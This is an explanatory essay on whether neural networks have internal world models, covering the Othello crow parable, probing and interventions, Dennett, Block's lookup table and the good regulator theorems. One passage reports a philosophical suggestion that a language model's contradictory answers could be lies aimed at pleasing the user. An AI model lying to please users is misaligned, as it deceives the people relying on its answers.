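# When does a system have an internal model? Evidence from behaviour and from internal states

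## What it means to say that a system has an internal model

An internal model, or world model, is a structure inside a system that represents the states of some domain, or how those states change, and that the system can use. A chess player who can follow a game blindfolded presumably has one. Psychologists have long argued over whether a rat that finds its way through a maze has one. AI researchers now have a similar argument about neural networks, because networks trained only to continue a sequence of words or game moves often behave as if they track what the sequence is about.

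Kenneth Li, a computer scientist, illustrated the difficulty with a parable credited to Martin Wattenberg in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). Two friends regularly play the board game Othello near an open window, speaking only to call out each move. A crow outside can hear the calls but cannot see the board. After many visits, the crow starts calling moves of its own, and nearly all of them are legal in the current position.

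So far the only evidence is the crow's behaviour, which fits two explanations. The crow may have learned patterns in the calls themselves, such as which openings are common, or that players name the corner squares late in the game. Or it may be keeping track of the discs. Then one of the players, cleaning the windowsill, finds two kinds of birdseed in a grid that looks like the final position of the last game. During the next game the seeds match the board, and the crow adjusts them after each call and looks them over before making its own. A person can now read the position off the sill, but the crow's calls may still not depend on the seeds. The visiting friend tests this by distracting the crow and rearranging the seeds. The crow then calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position, which shows that it uses the seeds to choose its calls.

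The prank is a good test because it changes the seeds without changing anything the crow has heard. A crow that went by the calls alone would have kept making moves that suit the real board. The prank also makes the seeds show the board incorrectly, and the possibility of error is part of what people mean by a representation, an internal state that stands for something. Li concludes only that the crow has a representation of the game that people can interpret and use to control what the crow does. This leaves open whether the crow understands Othello or has any idea what a good move is.

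### Why a list of moves hides the board

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on a board of eight columns, A to H, and eight rows, 1 to 8. To move, a player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips all the discs caught in this way. A player who cannot flip any discs passes. The player with more discs at the end wins. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, white discs start on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4.

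Suppose Black opens at C4. The white disc on D4 now sits between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White replies at C3, which puts D4 on a diagonal between white discs on C3 and E5, and D4 turns white again.

After the Othello moves "C4, C3", the disc at D4 has changed colour twice, although a listener has heard no mention of D4. Its colour affects which moves are legal next. With D4 white, Black may play C2, D3, E6 or F5. If D4 were black and every other disc stayed the same, D3 would be illegal, and B2 and F6 would become legal. So if the prank is to swap only the seed at D4, a crow that relies on its seeds should stop calling D3 and should treat B2 and F6 as legal.

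### Networks, probes and interventions

The crow stands in for a neural network that Li and co-authors trained only on lists of Othello moves. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. Each layer's calculation depends on many adjustable values, which training tunes until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones (here, the next move in a recorded game). The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are called its activations. These are the most likely counterpart of the seeds, because they change with each new list of moves, while the tuned values stay fixed after training.

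Researchers can't read a board position directly from a network's activations, which are long lists of numbers, so they train a probe. This is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some fact about the domain, such as whether square D4 on an Othello board is black, white or empty. They train it on games for which they know the answer, then test it on new ones. If it succeeds, the fact is decodable from the activations. The probe has to be small because a powerful one might work out the board itself from traces of the moves in the activations. To test whether the network uses the decoded fact, researchers perform an intervention. They change the activations to encode a black disc at D4 instead of a white one, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the network stops predicting D3 as a likely move.

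Language models can do something close to what the crow does when it lays out seeds and never consults them. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a long string of unrelated words generated by a random walk on a hidden grid, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. As the string went on, the models' activations came to mirror the grid. The models then saw word pairs that illustrated a rule, such as "two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, their accuracy was about 40%. When the researchers wrote the coordinates of every word into the prompt, some models passed 75%, so trouble with the rule cannot fully explain the errors. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert when it is decodable but plays no causal part in the response.

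One argument that models don't use the structure they represent from context rests largely on their poor performance. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put solved examples from other word grids ahead of the question, and the models answered better. A probe recovered the grid about as well as it had without the examples. But erasing the grid from the activations now harmed the answers more, relative to erasing a random portion of equal size, so the answers had come to depend more on the grid.

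### Models of how things are and of how they change

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought predicts events in three steps: it translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation. Craik compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds oscillations together so that their sum rises and falls as the tide does at a given place. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but Craik counted it as a model because it shares the tide's "relation-structure", meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter. An engineer can likewise work out in thought whether a bridge will bear a train, without building the bridge. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out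 alternatives before acting and pick the best. Craik also expected every such model to break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from what it models.

Craik's organism tries out alternatives, which the crow does not need to do. The crow's seeds are a state model, which shows how things are now. Trying out alternatives also takes a transition model, which gives the state that follows from a given state and action. If *s* is the position after C4 and C3, and *a* is the move D3 by Black, then a transition model computes *T*(*s*, *a*) = *s*′, the position with a black disc on D3 and D4 flipped to black. A crow that keeps its seeds up to date must deal with flips somehow, but it may not be able to work out the result of a move that nobody has called. A network might even recompute the whole position from the full list of moves each time, in which case it would have a state model but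 no internal step that corresponds to a single move.

Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a finer ordering of models, based on the questions they can answer, with lookup tables at the bottom. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Melanie Mitchell, 2025) explains the ordering using models of the solar system. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. Predicting what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% more massive requires a simulator that computes gravity.

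Some disputes about world models arise because the parties mean different kinds of model. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, the term normally means a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only a state model, which represents the current state. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network reduces a camera's view of the living room to a position on a floor plan and uses that position to steer. The vacuum cleaner has a world model by their definition even if no part of it predicts how turning its wheels will change its position.

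### Between surface statistics and a full model

The usual alternative to an internal model is surface statistics, which are regularities in the observed sequence that a system exploits without tracking what produces the sequence. The crow's first possible method, with its common openings and late corners, relies on them. Mitchell gives a medical example that involves photographs instead of a sequence. A network trained to classify skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photographs.

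A network that tracks the board still exploits a statistical regularity in the sequence of moves, because the moves determine the position. Someone with only the list of moves could, with enough patience, work out anything a player can work out from the board. The network differs from one without an internal model in how it gets from input to output. Li and colleagues describe its computation as passing through a representation of the process behind the data.

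A system can combine a model with habits or local rules. A crow might use seeds to track the centre of the board and rely on habit at the edges, or keep a full grid and consult it only when no familiar opening applies. It might also maintain the grid using many local rules, each of which works for a few squares and some of which conflict. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) reports evidence that the Othello network does something like this, and suggests that such a collection of rules would not adapt easily to a ten-by-ten board. Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a model with assorted heuristics. If a network only roughly meets their definition, they take that as evidence that it has a model that explains part of its behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly concludes that memorisation best explains some of language models' behaviour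 and internal representations best explain other parts. For a mixed system, it is more informative to describe how much of the domain the model covers and how much of the behaviour depends on it than to answer yes or no.

### What a model is, and what is evidence of one

People who argue over the crow may be asking what having a model consists in, or what would show that the crow has one. In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used polio to separate these two kinds of question. After researchers discovered the virus, doctors concluded that some patients who had all the symptoms but not the virus had not had polio. Putnam argued that this did not change the meaning of "polio", which had always referred to the disease normally responsible for those symptoms. The symptoms were evidence of the disease, and remained good evidence after the discovery, but the disease never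 consisted in them. Putnam was arguing against the doctrine that talk about pain is really talk about actual and possible behaviour. He replied that pain causes behaviour, and a cause does not consist in its effects.

Li and colleagues take a comparable line on world models. For them a model is an internal matter, and even perfect accuracy does not amount to having one, since a program could get every answer from a stored table. Someone who agrees with this can still treat behaviour as good evidence, just as a doctor can diagnose from symptoms. How good depends on how probable the behaviour would be with a model and how probable without one. By Bayes's rule,

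odds of a model after the observation = odds before × P(behaviour | model) / P(behaviour | no model).

If the crow calls legal moves only in the first few turns, the last ratio stays near 1, because a crow with a good memory for openings would do as well. The ratio rises if the crow is still calling legal moves forty moves into a game that nobody has played before, provided that no other shortcut would produce those calls.

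Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends the opposite answer for belief. It argues that to believe something is to have the right dispositions to behave, think and feel, whatever the underlying architecture. Someone who took this view of internal models could still use the seeds as evidence, because nobody observes all of a crow's potential behaviour, and the seeds are a reason to expect the unobserved part to match the rest.

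Internal criteria raise the same two questions. Suppose a network's activations encode the board, but no later computation uses that encoding. Li and colleagues' basic definition allows such a network to have a world model, and they add a causal role as a further condition. Matsutani and colleagues include the causal role in the definition itself, so for them the network has no world model. A third option is to require only that the system *can* use the structure, but then the definition has to specify what the system can use it for. For example, the models that Lepori and colleagues studied reliably continued the string of words when they generated directly from its end, but struggled when the string came in a user's message and they had to continue it in a separate reply. The grid was about equally visible in their activations in both cases.

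### What hangs on the answer

If a structure controls behaviour, people who can read it can also use it to steer the system, as the friend did with the seeds. It matters more whether the system's success will carry over to new situations. Li and colleagues remark that heated arguments over world models are often about this, more than about how well a system does on inputs it has already received. Researchers call a case out of distribution when it is unlike those the system was trained on, and shortcuts tend to fail on such cases. Mitchell describes a network that played the video game Breakout with apparent skill until researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels, which made its performance collapse. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. Its performance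 also dropped sharply when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, whereas a system with a consistent street map could have found a way round.

Having a model is a reason to expect that a system will cope with change, but it doesn't guarantee it. A state model of the streets does not by itself plan a detour, and if the system doesn't use the map to choose its route, it will still fail when a road is closed. Similarly, a system with a flawless model of an eight-by-eight board may not cope with a larger board or different rules for flipping pieces. A system without a model, on the other hand, may have enough local rules to cover every case it will actually meet.

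## Is the right behaviour enough?

We can predict the crow's next call well by assuming that it knows where the discs are and wants to name a legal move. Some philosophers think that having a model is nothing more than being predictable in this way. On their view, the seeds on the windowsill are at most evidence of what the crow will do, and a crow that made the same calls without any seeds would also have a model of the board.

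### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the best-known version of this view, which concerns belief, in *True Believers* (1981). He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance works out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed. People can predict when an alarm clock will ring in this way, without knowing what is inside it. An observer taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. A chess player can use this stance to predict that a computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett held that if observers can make many reliable predictions about something's behaviour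 from the intentional stance, it is a believer in the fullest sense, and it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

This definition risks counting everything as a believer. A lectern behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour. He does count the thermostat as a believer, though of the most minimal kind. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule that would exclude thermostats. Under it, talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common.

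Schwitzgebel's account defines belief by dispositions to act, think and feel, not by how well anyone can predict the believer. Other dispositional accounts mention only action. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote one by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire together. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Suppose the crow calls B2 after the Othello moves C4 and C3. It may believe the disc on D4 is black, which would make B2 legal, or it may know the disc is white and want to annoy the players. We can't tell from the call what the crow believes without also knowing what it wants.

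### Why defenders deny that this is "as if" talk

Robert Nozick objected that the intentional stance may be only a convenience for people with limited minds. On this view, a cleverer observer would not need to treat the crow as if it had beliefs. Nozick imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. Dennett answers that these Martians could still miss a real pattern. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, yet fail to see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

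In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture made of 900 dots that shows black and white bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the errors are few, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is much shorter. As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the description saves nothing. Two people may find different patterns in the same dots, one simple but often wrong and the other complicated but more accurate. Dennett counts both patterns as real if both people can make money betting on the next dot.

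Predicting a system's behaviour from its goal can take far less computation than simulating its parts. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off according to a single rule, and in principle they can be arranged into a general-purpose computer that plays chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine that includes such a computer would need ten trillion cells. An observer could predict the next chess move by applying the rule to every cell, generation after generation, or by working out which move is best.

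Dennett calls this position mild realism. He contrasts it with the view of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour corresponds to a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thinks that many small processes can jointly produce an orderly pattern even if none of them contains an outline of it. In the crow example, Fodor's view would require something like the seeds, while Dennett's would not.

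### Fitting beliefs to choices

Because the same call can come from different pairs of beliefs and desires, a method that recovered both from behaviour would be valuable. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that this is possible for an agent whose preferences are orderly enough. In Savage's framework, an act *f* leads to an outcome *f*(*s*) that depends on which state *s* of the world is the actual one. The agent must rank all acts, and satisfy several axioms. For example, an agent that prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* must prefer *f* to *h*. And if two acts have the same outcome in some states, what that shared outcome is must not affect which act the agent prefers. Given the full set of axioms, there is a probability function P and a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when

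Σ P(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ P(*s*) *u*(*g*(*s*)),

where the sums run over the possible states (the general version uses integrals). Only one probability function will do. So if a crow of this kind would rather have a peanut on condition that D4 is black than a peanut on condition that a fair coin lands heads, it gives "D4 is black" a probability above one half.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that even if an agent's policy is the best one for some world model P and utility function, this is no evidence of what the agent has learned. Their example is a policy that picks every action at random with equal probability. Generating random actions takes no knowledge of the world, yet it may be possible to find a world model and a utility function for which this policy is the best one. For instance, in a model where actions have no effect on what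 happens next, every action has the same expected utility, so picking at random is as good as anything else. The policy would be optimal under that model even if actions matter a great deal in the real environment.

The objection rules out treating a bare fit as evidence of learning. It is weaker against Dennett, who can treat the random agent like the lectern. Attributing beliefs to the agent doesn't help anyone predict its next action, and a long record of its actions has no description much shorter than the record itself. But predictability alone doesn't justify attributing beliefs either. A robot that always turns left is easy to predict, and it fits the hypothesis that it believes the reward is on the left. "It always turns left" predicts its behaviour just as well and is shorter. So the intentional description has to do better than simpler descriptions, as well as better than a list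 of everything the system did. Richens and colleagues approach the problem differently, with a theorem about agents that reach many different goals in their actual environment.

### Block's machine

Suppose that a system passes every behavioural test, and that treating it as a believer predicts it better than anything else does. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that it might still have no intelligence at all, where intelligence means the possession of thought or reason. His target was the idea that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever people say to it. The argument has four premises:

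1. If the right behaviour is enough for intelligence, then anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A large team with enough time could therefore list, in principle, all those in which one party's replies are sensible.
3. A simple machine could use the list to reply sensibly to anything for an hour. It would find the stored conversations that begin as the present one has, choose one, and type the next sentence in it.
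4. This machine is not intelligent.

So the right behaviour is not enough. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits its programmers with any joke it makes. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The man seems brilliant until people learn how he does it. Block adds that the machine is unintelligent because it processes information crudely, not because it echoes its programmers. An identical machine that came into being by cosmic accident would be no more intelligent.

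Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence. He doesn't require all intelligent systems to work alike, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their thinking works differently from ours.

It is easier to accept that the machine lacks an internal model than that it lacks intelligence. Li and colleagues discuss a stored table for noughts and crosses, and consider it unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. One can agree with them without having a theory of intelligence.

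### How big the table would have to be

For noughts and crosses, the table is small enough to build. Each row pairs a list of moves so far with the squares that are legal next, with the squares numbered 1 to 9 from the top left. Play can continue after 294,778 different lists of moves, counting the empty list, so the table needs that many rows, which a phone could store. A table for playing first, with one fixed reply to each thing the opponent might do, needs at most 1 + 8 + 48 + 192 + 384 = 633 rows. It would fit in a booklet, and with well-chosen replies, a player who followed it would never lose.

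The lists "1, 5, 9" and "9, 5, 1" lead to the same position, with crosses in two opposite corners and a nought in the centre. The table stores them as separate rows, so a misprint in one would leave the other unchanged. A player who kept track of the grid would have the same position in mind after either list, so any confusion about the centre square would affect their play in both cases.

Merging all the lists of moves that lead to the same position would shorten the table to 4,520 rows. But to use the shorter table, the machine has to work out which position a list leads to, and a system that does this is on its way to having a state model.

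Such a table would be far too large to build for Othello. A game lasts up to 60 moves, and if players have about ten legal moves to choose from each time, there are roughly 10^60 possible games. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so a table with one row per game would need some ten billion Earths, even if each row took up a single atom. A booklet for one player, with fixed replies to about 30 moves by the opponent, would still have about 10^30 rows. Merging move lists that lead to the same position doesn't make the table practical, since the upper limit on the number of possible disc arrangements is also close to 10^30.

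### What the replies concede

A lookup table for conversation would have to be much larger than one for Othello. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's exchange of a hundred sentences, and replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold for imaginary machines too. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot answer that Alan Turing never offered a definition of intelligence and needed to claim only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in conversation thinks (reported in McDermott, 2013, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*).

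Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different claims. Block's machine refutes the view that intelligence consists in a capacity for conversation, but it doesn't make conversation bad evidence of intelligence. If no complete table of Othello moves can exist, anyone who watches a system play Othello well can rule out that it is using one. But perfect play at noughts and crosses could come from a table, because a complete one would fit in a real booklet.

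A second line of reply starts from the fact that any system small enough to fit into the world must use far less storage than a full table would need, so it has to exploit regularities in its domain. McDermott mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek to require any candidate for intelligence to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. Block discusses a similar amendment, which says a system must also avoid an exponential explosion in how much it searches. He credits Dennett with pressing the point and says Dennett accepts the amended definition.

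Block thinks this amendment concedes the point, since it adds a condition on what happens inside the system. He also doubts that it works. A cleverly packed table might qualify if a system only has to delay the combinatorial explosion for long enough. Requiring a system to avoid the explosion altogether might rule out people, because nobody knows whether human thought avoids it.

A compressed system must have some structure, but that structure doesn't have to be a model of the domain. Block imagines a hybrid that combines a modest table with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which answered any sentence containing the word "father" with a stock reply about fathers. These tricks worked well enough that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. An Othello program could save a great deal of space with the rule "never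 name a square twice", which is always correct but contains no information about the colour of any disc. The need for compression is therefore a reason to look for structure in a system, but it doesn't show which structure the system has.

Other critics doubt that intuitions about a machine of this size are worth much. Block partly agrees. He concedes that judgements about strange thinking machines are easy to manipulate, and mentions William Lycan's observation that a person shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing in someone's brain might see nothing that looked like experience. But the intuition about the booklet for noughts and crosses doesn't involve anything strange or enormous. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine is unintelligent but blames its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. That explanation doesn't work for the booklet, because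 it plays without fault.

McDermott points out that nobody has to write the table by hand. If cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could turn that program into a table that gives the same replies. The table would be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the program should grant them to the table. The table would also have to reproduce the program's pauses, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if the machine didn't.

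This is less convincing for internal models than for intelligence. A programmer could write a program that tracks the grid in noughts and crosses, run it on all 294,778 lists, and save the answers in a table. The program that produced the table had a model of the grid, but the table doesn't have one. When someone looks up a row, nothing changes from nought to cross or from empty to full, and there is no stored square that one could alter to see whether the answers change.

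Several of these replies reintroduce facts about a system's interior by limiting its size or how much it searches. Dennett makes a similar point. A simple thermostat could equally control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. As it gains eyes, a way to hear complaints about the cold, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, there are fewer and fewer other jobs it could do, and it needs a much more complicated interior. At that point, he says, people naturally speak of a representation of the environment in the system, or implicit in its organisation. So Dennett agrees that rich behaviour requires rich internal structure, but he disagrees with Fodor about whether particular beliefs must correspond to particular parts of that structure.

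### Two ways to judge a language model

Goldstein and Levinstein (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) apply both approaches to language models. They call views like Dennett's interpretationism. The opposing view, representationalism, holds that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. They ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which is more than having an internal model. They think language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs. Under this distinction, a network could track an Othello board without believing anything about it.

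For an interpretationist, the case for attributing beliefs and desires to a system rests on behaviour that looks planned. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. A study that Goldstein and Levinstein cite found that an older version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals if it had already played the responder. Coding agents are better evidence. They break a goal into steps, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a file contains a bug and wanting to fix it.

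The authors see instability as perhaps the most serious threat to this picture. If small changes in a question's wording lead to quite different behaviour, it is hard to find one set of beliefs and goals that predicts all of it. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, so that the one playing chess has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or there might be a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case contradictory answers could be lies rather than evidence that the model lacks beliefs. But almost any reply could be an attempt to please someone, so attributing this goal to the model has little value unless it helps people predict which reply the model will give. Dennett makes the same objection to attributing beliefs and goals to a lectern.

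Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist has an easier job, because behavioural evidence about language models is much more limited than it is for people, while researchers have complete access to a model's internals. But having access to the internals doesn't mean understanding them. Instability is also a problem here, since an internal state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not have a steady enough role to count as a belief.

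Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, explain why test scores can't replace the study of mechanisms. In 2023 one researcher reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. When another researcher made small changes to the stories that didn't affect the reasoning required, the model did much worse. The original stories may well have been in its training data. Millière and Buckner add that psychologists can infer a child's abilities from such a test because they have independent grounds for their assumptions about how children's minds work. A language model might pass the test in a different way, so the same score is weaker evidence that it has those abilities.

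The philosopher Alex Grzankowski draws a similar lesson from attempts to judge GPT-4's intelligence by its answers. He argues that it matters how a system arrives at an answer, so researchers should study the activations and weights that produce it to find out what they represent and which algorithms they carry out.

An interpretationist can accept much of this. The altered stories are themselves a behavioural test, and the model's failures on them count against attributing the ability, even without looking inside. The two approaches differ on a system that passes every variation anyone can devise. The interpretationist would say it has the ability, whatever its internals are like, while Grzankowski would still want to know how it passes. Looking inside can also help us assess a system that fails. Millière and Buckner note that people make mistakes through tiredness or lack of memory without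 lacking the underlying competence, and a network could also fail despite having the competence.

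## Proofs that competent behaviour requires a model

Block's machine converses well without a model of anything, so conversing well doesn't logically require one, but other kinds of competence might. Several researchers have tried to prove that any system that does well enough at a wide enough range of tasks must have a model of its surroundings. If they are right, an observer could infer a model from competence alone.

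### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances. A thermostat is a regulator, and so is a brain, which keeps its owner alive. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that successful regulation requires a model, and that the brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

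Their theorem is much more modest. The system is in some state *s*, the regulator makes a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*).

The entropy of the outcomes is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so that *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to one state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response with the more common outcome, so it isn't optimal. If both responses lead to the same outcome, a regulator that always chose one of them would be simpler.

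In the good regulator theorem, a "model" is any response that depends on the state in a fixed way, including a constant response. Suppose a photographer wants the light in a darkroom to stay the same, and closed shutters keep it dark in any weather. Always keeping the shutters closed gives a perfectly predictable outcome without randomness, so it satisfies the theorem. But this rule ignores the weather, so nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, makes the same objection to calling such a regulator a model. Predictability is also an odd standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would meet it.

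### Two repairs

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the 1970 proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that copied the state would count as a model of the system. To fix this, Wentworth has the regulator first receive some data *X* about the system and store information from it. The regulator acts only after later information determines which task it faces.

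A hiker reads a weather forecast in the morning and can't look at it again. If the only later decision is whether to put on a raincoat, the hiker needs to remember only whether rain is likely enough to bother. If someone may later offer a bet on the weather at any odds, the hiker has to remember the exact probabilities. Wentworth proves that if the possible tasks are varied enough, and the regulator acts optimally while storing as little as possible, then what it stores must correspond exactly to P(*S*|*X*), the probabilities of the system's states given the data. This conclusion about the regulator's interior depends on an assumption about the interior, that the regulator stores nothing it doesn't need.

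Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They wanted a theorem that would also cover the many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. In their framework, an observer decides which combined states of agent and environment are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combined states that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. The observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states in this set as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with it. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses.

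A thermostat is meant to keep a room between 18 and 22°C. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then turns the heater on if the temperature is below 20 and off otherwise. If the heater starts on at 18 or 19, or off at 20, 21 or 22, the room stays within the range forever. An observer can therefore say that when the heater is off, the thermostat believes the room is at 20, 21 or 22. But the system also never leaves the smaller set made up of "on at 19" and "off at 20". An observer who chooses that set will say that when the heater is off, the thermostat believes the room is at exactly 20, and nothing in the thermostat determines which observer is right.

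So under the repaired theorem, the model attributed to an agent belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Virgo and colleagues say this explicitly and compare their approach to Dennett's intentional stance. They also accept that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief they assign to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs would change with every clue. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the theorem doesn't distinguish models that never change from those that change with new evidence.

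### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues reject the 1970 theorem because a constant policy can satisfy it. In their own theorem, they assume a more competent agent and aim to show that it has an accurate transition model of its actual environment. They were responding in part to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal one.

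The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s*′ with some probability *P*, which doesn't change over time. The agent sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, each of which requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions, either at once, at the next moment or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

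The agent's policy maps the goal and the history so far to the next action. A failure rate of δ means that, for every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such a policy can calculate an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with

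|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

### How either-or goals reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the robot an either-or goal. The robot must press a red or blue button and then push the door five times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times; if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. After pressing a button, the robot can improve its chances only by returning to the door until it has made all five attempts. A perfect agent therefore presses the button for the more probable result.

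| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | Blue |
| 1 | 3% | 97% | Blue |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | Blue |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | Blue |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | Red |

The robot switches to red at *k* = 4. A perfect agent would do this only if *P* were between about 0.69 and 0.87, so the observer could narrow *P* to that range if the robot were perfect. For agents with a low failure rate, the proof's estimate of *P* is the switching point minus one half, divided by the number of pushes, which gives 3.5/5 = 0.7. This matches the true value exactly only by luck. The observer needs only the robot's choice of button for each *k*, so nobody has to push the door.

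A robot with δ = 0.2 may choose the less likely result if that result's chance is at least 80% of the other's. The chances are that close only at *k* = 3, where the robot could press red and the estimate would then be 0.5.

Five pushes correspond to *n* = 11, because the goal is to press a button and then, five times, push the door and get a particular result. For *P* = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the bound on the error is about 0.22 at *n* = 11 and about 0.07 at *n* = 101, which corresponds to fifty pushes. For an agent with δ = 0.9, which may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the bound at *n* = 101 is 0.22, the same as for a perfect agent at *n* = 11, so longer goals can compensate for poorer performance. But the agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If *P* = 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at *n* = 101 is 0.014, which is larger than *P* itself, so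 the estimate might be zero.

### The experiment and its limits

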